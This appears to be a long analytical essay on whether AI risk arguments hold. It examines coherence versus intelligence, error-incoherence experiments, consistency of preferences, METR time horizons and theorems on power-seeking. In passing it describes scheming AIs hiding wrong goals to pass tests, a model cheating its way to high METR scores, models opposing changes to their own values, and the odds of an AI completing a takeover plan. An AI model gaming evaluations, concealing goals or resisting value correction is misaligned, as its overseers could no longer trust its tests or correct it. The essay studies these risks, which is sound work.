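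Within each category, the entities that one group judged more intelligent tended to be those that the other group judged less coherent. AI models were also judged far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that building advanced AI was unlikely to result in superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal. He still expected incoherent AI to cause harm, but harm more like industrial accidents or misinformation.

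Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot, and it is weak evidence. The scientists agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have been answering different questions. He had asked how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function, how well it fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A person with many unrelated hobbies would do badly on the first measure but could do well on the last. Anthropic, whose researchers tested the hypothesis on AI models in 2026, described the survey's finding carefully, saying that smarter entities are "subjectively judged" to behave less coherently.

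Simple things may also look coherent because they are easy to describe. An oak tree does much the same thing all its life, so it can seem to pursue growth single-mindedly, yet it won't pull a lever that dispenses water when it is short of water. A rat might learn to pull the lever, though its behaviour is much harder to sum up. Sohl-Dickstein raised a related worry, that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so because we understand fewer of their actions.

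Another problem is that the list includes only institutions that someone thought of. Suppose that cleverness and coherence are unrelated, and that equal numbers of institutions have both qualities, only cleverness, only coherence, and neither. If nobody has heard of those with neither, every institution on the list that isn't clever will be coherent, but only half of the clever ones will be. Cleverness and coherence would then appear to conflict even though neither affects the other.

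### Capability multiplied by coherence

Suppose the survey was right anyway. More intelligent systems could still be more effective, as Sohl-Dickstein recognised. He suggested that an entity's effectiveness is roughly

effectiveness = total capability × fraction applied coherently.

If capability rises a hundredfold while the coherent fraction falls to a tenth of what it was, the system becomes ten times as effective. More generally, if the coherent fraction is proportional to C^(−a), where C is capability, effectiveness is proportional to C^(1 − a). Greater intelligence then makes the system less effective only if a is more than 1. We can't determine from the survey whether a is more than 1, because rankings show which of two entities is more coherent but not by how much. The scientists who ranked intelligence were also told to ignore how effectively each entity used it.

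One critic called the same product "general competence" and argued that it should replace "intelligence" throughout the case for AI risk. Companies want AI that gets work done, so they train for general competence, and customers select for it when they choose what to buy. A brilliant system that kept losing track of what it was doing would struggle to take over the world, but companies would also have trouble selling it.

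This is a good answer to the claim that AI will become less effective as it becomes more intelligent, but it doesn't show that AI will pursue one lasting goal, as the paperclip maximiser does. A company that sells a coding agent needs it to keep working on the task until the program works. Its customers aren't paying for it to have the same goal in every conversation, so market pressure could make AI very coherent within each task without giving it any goal that lasts longer. Grace's doubts about goal-directedness apply to goals that persist across tasks.

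Other critics thought that safety depends on how much influence a system has on the world, not on how coherent it is. Humans have enormous influence despite their incoherence. They build roads and helicopters, which would hardly come about by accident. An amoeba may be more coherent than a person, but someone who pours bleach down the drain can kill it without meaning it any harm. A second species that was only as coherent as humans but much more capable could still be dangerous.

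These examples show that a powerful agent can harm others without being more coherent than they are, but not that incoherence makes no difference. Killing amoebas takes no planning, but taking power from people who are trying to prevent it might take years of consistent effort. Human institutions manage such efforts fairly often, though, and even the US Congress, which is not especially coherent, passes binding laws.

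### Relative and absolute coherence

Part of this disagreement comes from the word "coherence". A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique of the 2026 experiments, proposed separating two meanings. Relative coherence is how well an agent coordinates its parts, compared with what small rearrangements of those parts could achieve. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together.

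A nematode worm has few parts and little scope for wasting them. The commenter suggested that a nematode might have more relative coherence than a human, and a human more than the first AI that is substantially smarter than us. The order would be reversed for absolute coherence. Similarly, Google may have been better coordinated when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can do far more now. Someone who crams a mathematics textbook becomes more capable, because they can solve new problems, but less coherent in the relative sense, because they have also learned many theorems that don't yet connect with anything else they know.

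With this distinction, both sides can be right. The survey probably measured something like relative coherence, which may well fall as systems grow more complicated. Absolute coherence, which a long project requires, can rise at the same time. Another commenter added that an intelligent agent might deliberately tolerate its inconsistencies, because fixing them takes effort that could go towards its goals. This also weakens Omohundro's argument that advanced AI will repair its inconsistencies, since it would do so only where the repair is worth the effort.

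### Intelligence and success among people

Grace's income figures and Barak and Edelman's data on Swedish chief executives both suggest that intelligence brings people only modest success. The executives' average score corresponds to an IQ of about 113. About one man in five scores higher, and hardly any of those men run a large company.

The Swedish average hides a stronger effect, however. Suppose that the scores of chief executives follow a bell curve as wide as everyone else's, only with its centre 0.85 standard deviations higher. Someone who scores z standard deviations above the mean is then

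e^(0.85z)

times as likely to become a chief executive as someone with an average score. For an IQ of 130, z is 2, and the chance is about five and a half times as high. It is still tiny, because there are very few such jobs. Intelligence may also deserve less credit than this suggests, since children from well-off families may have better schooling and better connections as well as higher scores.

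Income and rank are imperfect measures of effectiveness because they show how well people get what they want only if they want money or power. Andrew Wiles worked for years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and it would be odd to call him ineffective for earning less than a property developer.

A more serious limitation is that people are all rather similar in intelligence. Height might predict salary poorly among professional basketball players because they are all tall, but that wouldn't mean someone of average height would do just as well. The gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is far larger than the gap between chief executives and clerks, and it has made a far larger difference to who controls whom. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence either, since humans also have language and thousands of years of shared discoveries.

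The human evidence therefore counts only against the idea that an AI slightly more intelligent than the best humans would automatically rise to the top.

### Which meaning supports which step

If "intelligence" means reasoning and problem-solving, there is now excellent evidence that AI can exceed the best humans, at least in parts of mathematics. This evidence supports the first step of the standard argument, that people will build superhuman systems. It gives much less support to the later step, that these systems will overcome human resistance, because proving theorems doesn't involve overcoming an opponent.

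If general intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many environments, it implies effectiveness in pursuing goals almost by definition, provided that the system can handle the real world. But this definition makes it harder to show that a system is generally intelligent, because success at writing proofs is no longer enough. Varied practical work, such as the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, provides better evidence, but the results there are less impressive and the tasks still don't involve an opponent.

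Instrumental intelligence and the orthogonality thesis together support the claim that a very capable system could be misaligned. None of these meanings of intelligence supports the claim that the system will seek power. To do that, it must also have a goal that outlasts its current task and enough absolute coherence to act on that goal. Human history shows that it doesn't need much relative coherence.

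Müller and Cannon were right to suspect that the argument can change its meaning partway through, but they misidentified where this happens. The easier mistake is to confuse a machine that is better than us at solving problems with one that is better than us at achieving its goals.

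## Whether capable models fail consistently or at random

An AI can fail at a task in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to book a hundred flights to Sydney, Australia. If the agent sends all the passengers to Sydney, Nova Scotia, it has a consistent fault and is in effect pursuing the wrong goal. If it sends one passenger to Lima and another to Oslo, it isn't pursuing any particular goal. The standard argument for AI risk is mostly about consistent faults, because seizing power would take many actions towards the same end.

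Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis that more intelligent systems behave less coherently rested on a survey of opinions. In 2026 he and four colleagues tested it by measuring the mistakes of AI models.

### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, borrowed a standard tool from statistics. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the individual answers differ from that average. Together they make up the whole error:

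error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if the average answer is right and only individual answers stray from it.

The formula is easiest to follow for a software test that a program either passes or fails. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose that the model's programs pass with probability p. The average score is then p and the target is 1, so

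bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p), and error = 1 − p.

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which here equals p, the probability that the model passes the test. A model that passes nine times in ten therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.9, while one that passes once in ten has 0.1. On a single test like this, error-incoherence rises whenever the model improves.

A high error-incoherence score also doesn't mean that a model makes many random errors. A hypothetical weak model with a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 has a total error of 0.40 and an error-incoherence of 0.25. A better hypothetical model with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03 has a total error of 0.04 and an error-incoherence of 0.75. The better model's error-incoherence is three times as high, even though its bias and variance are both lower.

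### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. All date from 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of December 2026. The models answered difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and safety questions, such as whether they would accept being switched off. They also tried to fix 500 real software bugs (SWE-bench). For a more controlled test, the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

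The clearest finding was that, on every kind of task, errors were more random when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. One reader of the paper thought this was trivially true because harder tasks take longer and lead to more mistakes, but more mistakes don't automatically mean that a larger share of them are random. In the software example, a lower pass rate reduces error-incoherence, and on SWE-bench, models made more errors on longer tasks and those errors were more random.

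Difficulty isn't the whole explanation either. The researchers also compared attempts at the same question that were longer than the median with those that were shorter. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were substantially more random.

When the researchers used the models' settings to allow more reasoning, errors became slightly less random for every model except Sonnet 4. So long reasoning doesn't necessarily make models erratic. It may instead be a sign that a model is struggling, just as a student who writes six pages on a question that usually takes two may well be lost, even though students do better with more time.

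The results for model size were less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate on all questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Google's Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern on the general-knowledge questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

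The imitation optimisers gave the strongest support for the hot mess hypothesis. They ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and in the larger ones bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. However, the training data contained only correct steps towards the right point, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from data that fitted several goals equally well or rewarded the wrong one.

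If a model's random errors are independent, averaging E of its answers divides the variance by E without changing the bias. The researchers confirmed that variance fell this way when they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini. Averaging three answers from the better of the two imaginary models would halve its total error, from 0.04 to 0.02. This works for exam questions but is less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't repeat an action such as sending an email and then average the results.

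### The dispute about what this means

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, objected that this conclusion relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent", which has little to do with the technical one. A rock does the same thing every time, so it would count as perfectly coherent. A defender of the paper answered that it was about highly capable systems, so it doesn't matter how the measure treats rocks. That is fair, but the measure also has trouble with highly capable systems. A system that almost never fails, and whose rare failures are random, would score close to 1 on incoherence,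 yet it could pursue a goal far more consistently than any human.

The critique also argued that trends in small models don't extend to superintelligence. In most of the experiments that varied model size, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. Even among the Gemma 3 models, it fell on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group. The smallest imitation optimisers had a large bias because they weren't good enough to follow the path, which is different from pursuing a goal their developers didn't intend.

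The most important objection is that the experiments depend on the assumption that the AI is not scheming, which means hiding a wrong goal until it has an opportunity to act on it. A scheming AI would have strong reason to answer the test questions correctly. Any mistakes it made might be random slips, which would look harmless even if it consistently pursued its hidden goal.

Another reader pointed out that randomness is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors picks each move at random with equal probability, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. The player's moves would vary widely over repeated games, but that variance would not be a sign of confusion.

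The paper also argued on theoretical grounds that only a tiny fraction of the ways a complicated system could behave over time amount to optimising a fixed goal, so developers shouldn't expect to get an optimiser without considerable effort. The critique replied that only a tiny fraction produce grammatical English either, and language models do that very well. Training is a directed search, so the rarity of a behaviour among all possible systems is little evidence of how hard it is to train.

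One of the paper's authors conceded part of this, writing that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author added that the experiments didn't cover how many errors models make, or whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence.

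The revised versions of *The Hot Mess of AI* and its blog post are more careful. An earlier abstract stated that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, whereas the new one makes this claim only about their failures. The blog post used to call the results "evidence" about future AI failures. It now calls them "a piece of evidence" and describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. But the revised abstract still suggests a future in which AIs are "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal".

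The paper's defender offered a better argument for that claim than the paper did. If AI becomes competent at almost everything before it reliably learns what people want, its failures should be competent and consistent, like those of a game-playing program that learned to run to the right when it was supposed to collect a coin. If its failures are mostly random, this is some evidence that AI isn't becoming competent faster than it is becoming aligned. The defender thought this was extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI, which seems right. It is even weaker if schemers are likely, since they would pass the tests.

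### Whether models have consistent preferences

Right and wrong answers can't show whether a model prefers some states of the world to others. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models about their preferences directly. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had the models choose between pairs of them in both orders. They then looked for a single set of utilities that would predict the choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

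P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, for example, the model should prefer the better outcome about 92% of the time.

Such utilities predicted a model's choices better the larger the model was. Circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago, appeared in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values.

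This looks like the opposite of a hot mess, but later studies found more inconsistency. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reasoned that anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 met this standard across all seven versions in only 41.3% of cases. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini met it in 54.1%, so coherence didn't simply rise with size.

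The test is strict, because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. If seven different results were in random order, only one case in 5,040 would pass. These models are therefore far from both random behavior and a fixed utility function. Reasoning raised the pass rate to 58.6% for GPT-5.4 and 74.3% for Mini. This fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that larger reasoning budgets usually make errors a little less random.

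Whether a model looks consistent also depends on what researchers vary. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models choosing between investments rarely had circular preferences, but often gave different weight to identical investments when the labels or the order changed. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders. This is a reasonable way to look for an underlying preference, but it can hide the effect of order, because a model that always picks the first option would appear indifferent.

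Models' stated preferences may not guide their behaviour either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a single ranking predicted about 94% of unseen choices by seven newer models, but it also reported a gap between such preferences and what models do. Models' estimates of other people's preferences can be inconsistent too. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise a model's estimates of what a person would pay for things.

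Together, these studies suggest that models do tend to prefer some outcomes to others, but that irrelevant details can often override these preferences. Such a model could favour the same bad outcome in most conversations even if it is far from a perfect maximiser.

### Staying on course through long tasks

METR's time horizons measure a more practical kind of consistency. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

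The individual figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so progress through that range was easier than the same proportional progress later.

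The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks and for their failed attempts. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

One LessWrong reader found it ridiculous to suggest that AI was becoming less coherent while companies competed to build agents that could stay on course for longer. But longer horizons are compatible with random errors. Suppose an agent makes fatal slips at a constant random rate, and its horizon is h. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

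2^(−t/h).

If the slips become half as frequent, the horizon doubles, even though every remaining failure is still random.

Real failures don't fit this simple model very well. It implies that an agent with a 12-hour horizon should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about four hours, but METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 at 80% reliability was only about one hour. Opus 4.6 evidently fails some fairly short tasks for reasons other than bad luck.

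*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Staying on course for hours is less impressive when an automatic check shows whether the work is right, and a plan to gain power over people would seldom come with such a check.

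METR also found a consistent failure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR couldn't give it a reliable time horizon. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The model was evidently good at getting high scores in ways its testers didn't want.

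Hägele and colleagues had warned about this sort of failure. They divided bias into how far a model's behaviour departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. Better training can reduce the first, along with variance, but a model that perfectly learns the wrong objective will still do the wrong thing. They believed that the objectives in their own tasks weren't seriously wrong, so their results can't show how common this problem will be, and they recommended more research on it.

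### Easy questions and repeated success

Simple questions are a good test for random failure, because a model that can answer one should answer it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, they succeeded on an average of only 86% of the groups.

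If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 16 answers right in a row is

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%.

The best models did much better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six tries, and the rest came from questions it got right only some of the time.

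The most reliable model failed the most consistently. GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of the questions wrong on a single try and 2.1% wrong when allowed four. The much weaker GPT-6 Luna's error rate fell from about 25% on a single try to 15% with four. Hägele and colleagues likewise found that larger models made fewer and less random errors on easy questions.

However, consistent errors needn't come from a wrong goal. About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in interpreting pictures, and a model that miscounts mugs every time is perceiving them poorly rather than pursuing a hidden goal. More reasoning barely helped with pictures. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, switching from low to high reasoning effort raised the share of groups with 16 right answers from 55% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% in vision.

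Models would fail less often in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of several earlier models had already gotten wrong. Working without tools, people got about 91% of the original questions right on a single try, fewer than the best models did. Nobody tested whether people could give 16 right answers in a row.

### Accidents and lasting goals

Random failure makes accidents likely when AI does a lot of work. If an agent makes a damaging mistake once in 10,000 actions, the chance of at least one in 10,000 actions is about 63%. Testing may not reveal the danger, because an agent that fails 5% of the time has about a 21% chance of passing 30 tests in a row.

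Random failures are easier to protect against than consistent ones if there is time to check the work. Suppose three copies of a model each give the wrong answer 1% of the time, and the majority answer is used. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If all three copies have the same fault, taking the majority answer won't correct it. A consistent fault is easier to reproduce once someone has found it, but until then it could cause thousands of copies to fail at once.

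Random errors would also make a long takeover plan harder to complete. An AI that carries out each of 500 steps correctly 99% of the time has less than a 1% chance of completing them all without an error. But this only protects people if the errors ruin the plan. If the AI notices its mistakes and can try each step up to three times, its chance of success rises to about 99.95%. A real plan would be harder because some mistakes would alert people or couldn't be undone, but a system that often makes random errors can still reach a distant goal.

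Random *goals* would be much more reassuring. An AI that wanted something different in every conversation would have trouble carrying out any long plan, and its copies would often work against each other. The experiments on error-incoherence don't show that AI has random goals, because they measured how models fail at tasks with a known right answer. The studies of preferences test this more directly, and they found some stable tendencies among a lot of noise.

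We should therefore expect accidents from models that fail at random, but random failure is only a weak reason to rule out the sustained pursuit of a wrong goal. Companies are working hard to remove random failures because customers want agents that finish the job. That should prevent many accidents, but it won't correct a fault like GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and a more reliable model with the same fault would cheat more consistently.

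## Whether seeking power requires optimal decisions

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources and stay switched on. Researchers have since proved versions of this claim for simplified agents. The best-known theorem covered only agents that always make the best possible choice, which a sceptic could say no real system does. A later, more general theorem also covers agents that choose badly.

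### Why most goals favour keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that move between a finite number of states, such as the positions in a video game. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as it can over time. The paper examines what such an agent would do under most reward functions.

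Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the "off" state is worth 1/2 on average, while the better of the two states in the room is worth 2/3. With n states to choose from, the average is n/(n + 1). Turner and colleagues based their definition of power on this idea. The power of a state s is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

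POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the total reward that an optimal agent collects from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent gets regardless of what it does next. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

The proof that entering the room is best for most goals relies on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes switching off the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the states in the room makes entering the room the best choice. Every reward function that makes switching off best therefore has a partner that makes staying on best, so those that make switching off best can't be in the majority. Turner and colleagues applied a more general version of this argument to Pac-Man, where a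 player who runs into a ghost dies and can do nothing more. Most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

The theorem assumes optimal behavior, but even superhuman systems rarely behave optimally in complicated environments. The paper acknowledges this serious limitation and says its main conclusions should hold for imperfect agents too, but it doesn't prove this.

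### Retargetability

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A decision process is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its goal, can lead it to choose different outcomes.

To make this exact, let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the process picks an outcome in A when its settings are θ. We can rearrange the settings, for example by swapping the values that the process puts on two outcomes. All the rearrangements of θ together make up its orbit. The process is retargetable n times from A to B if there are n rearrangements, φ₁ to φₙ, that meet these conditions for every setting θ in the orbit that favours A:

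- Each rearrangement makes the process favour B, so f(B | φᵢθ) > f(A | φᵢθ).
- Each rearranged setting is one that the process can actually have.
- Different rearrangements never lead to the same setting, even if they start from different ones.

Theorem 3.6 in the paper states that if a process is retargetable n times from A to B, every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. In symbols,

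#{θ′ : f(B | θ′) > f(A | θ′)} ≥ n × #{θ′ : f(A | θ′) > f(B | θ′)},

where # means "the number of" and θ′ runs over the orbit.

The proof works by counting settings, and it doesn't require the process to choose well. Suppose that k settings in the orbit favour A, and apply φ₁ to all of them. We can undo a rearrangement, so it never turns two different settings into the same one. This gives us k different settings that all favour B. Applying φ₂ to the original k settings gives another k that favour B, and so on up to φₙ. None of these groups overlap, so at least n × k settings favour B.

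### Pac-Man with good, bad and careless players

Turner and Tadepalli illustrated the theorem with a simplified Pac-Man that has three endings. The player dies by running into a ghost, or survives and finishes with a cherry or an apple. We can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the endings in six ways. The table gives the chance of survival for four kinds of player.

| Utility of ghost, cherry, apple | Optimal | Utility-minimising | Noisy | Content with 3 or more |
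|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 5, 10, 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 100% | 0% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0, 5, 10 | 100% | 0% | over 99.9% | 100% |

The optimal player dies only when the ghost is worth 10, which happens in two of the six orders. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's in those two orders gives the other four, in which the player survives. The player is therefore retargetable twice, and the theorem correctly implies that at least twice as many orders favour survival as death.

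The utility-minimising player always picks the worst ending, but it also survives in four of the six orders, because the worst ending is usually a fruit. The noisy player follows the Boltzmann rule, choosing each ending with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the ending's utility and T, the "temperature", controls how random the choice is. At T = 1, it favours survival in four of the six orders.

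The last player picks at random among all endings worth at least 3. It favours survival in two of the six orders, favours death in none, and is indifferent in the other four. The theorem still holds, since two is at least twice zero. But Turner and Tadepalli's caption gives the share of orders that favour survival as two-thirds for all four players, and for this player the correct share is one-third.

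A process that always picks the ghost dies under all six orderings of the utilities. Reordering them never changes its choice, so it isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Grace's household robot, which tidies by fixed reflexes, might be similar if no change of goal could make it do anything else.

Averaged over the six orders, the noisy player survives two-thirds of the time at any temperature. But more noise makes the orders more alike. At a temperature of 20, the player survives about 58% of the time even when the ghost is worth 10, so it favours survival in all six orders. It is getting closer to a player that picks an ending at random, which survives two-thirds of the time. Poor judgement therefore doesn't remove the tendency to survive. But a random player usually survives without wanting anything, so "seek" can mean very little in these theorems.

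### Competence instead of optimality

A player that picks an ending at random still has to choose actions that lead to it. Someone who turns a steering wheel at random will drive into a ditch rather than to a random town.

Turner and Tadepalli made the same point with Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, never got out of the first room, so rewards outside it couldn't influence what the algorithm learned. DQN wasn't good enough at exploring to be retargetable away from that room. A better algorithm might be able to reach a sword three rooms away. If the key in the first room were worth more than the sword, the player might stay there, but if the two values were swapped, it would leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect AI systems to become more retargetable as they become more capable.

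On this account, an AI needs enough skill to reach a position of power, but its decisions don't need to be optimal. People can usually redirect a useful general-purpose system to many different tasks, so retargetability is a much more realistic assumption than optimality.

Whether most settings lead an agent to preserve itself also depends on what the settings assign values to. Suppose that the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If its settings assign values to moves, most of them favour one of the four fatal moves. If they assign values to where the player ends up, most favour the ladder, because a living player can reach far more places. Turner and Tadepalli accept that an AI that values moves would be less worrying, but they think it would also be less useful.

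### Most settings and likely settings

The theorems count possible settings without considering how likely each one is. Suppose developers want a Pac-Man that runs into the ghost, and they succeed 95% of the time. Pac-Man will then survive only about 5% of the time, even though four of the six settings favour survival. Turner and colleagues noted that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but added that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad behaviour.

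*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) makes this objection with an example. Someone who meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her. If we randomly shuffled the values of these acts, helping would be best only a quarter of the time. That is no reason to expect a fairly decent person to harm her, because decent people don't get their values at random. AI developers don't choose goals at random either. If Amodei is right that training mostly selects among humanlike personas, the resulting motives will be far from a random sample, though some could still be bad.

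Thorstad also showed that the count depends on how we divide the outcomes. He imagined replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless dream states that an AI can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the Pac-Man example, we could replace death by ghost with ten different dreams. If the twelve endings had different utilities in a random order, one of the two fruits would be the best ending only a sixth of the time.

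The natural reply is that a sensible AI would value all the dreams about equally, since an AI that wants paperclips, for instance, gets none in any of them. But this reply depends on an assumption about the AI's goals, so the number of states is no longer enough to show what it would choose. If the AI did value the dreams differently, developers could make it safe by offering it Dreamland. They couldn't count on this, though, because a real AI would probably care about something outside its dreams.

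### Having power and pursuing it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve various goals, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by hoarding resources first.

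To test the claim about power, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random. These desires can concern how the agent spends its time as well as what it ends up with. For example, an agent that loves calculating digits of π might rather continue than stop to turn humanity into computers. Gallow proves that for any two acts in a one-off decision, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either.

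When there are more than two acts, random desires produce a slight bias towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble averages over good and bad results, so it is less likely to be the best option. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, the most predictable act is best about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%. This bias doesn't clearly favour survival, because a highly disruptive AI might make the future more predictable by shutting itself down.

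Gallow finds two other biases, one towards preserving one's desires and one towards acts that allow more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the first, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The second fits the Pac-Man result well, since a player who avoids the ghost can still choose between the fruits. But Gallow doesn't think this second bias amounts to a bias towards acquiring resources or power in the ordinary sense.

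Wanting some power is also very different from taking it from everyone else. Thorstad wants to be paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An AI might likewise value its options without valuing them enough to disempower humanity. It can also preserve some options without taking anything from others, as Pac-Man does when he avoids a ghost. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but wrote that they didn't yet formally understand when seeking power leads to disempowering others.

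### Goals that come from training

In the dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. In their paper, Turner and Tadepalli cautioned about applying theorems on power-seeking to trained systems, because rewards change a neural network during training but don't necessarily teach it to pursue reward, especially in new situations. They speculated that different rewards would still give an AI different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Thorstad replied that this claim goes well beyond the theorems and needs its own argument.

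Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to close part of this gap by considering only goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. For example, one program ran to the right when it was supposed to collect a coin. During its training on the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" both fitted its behaviour.

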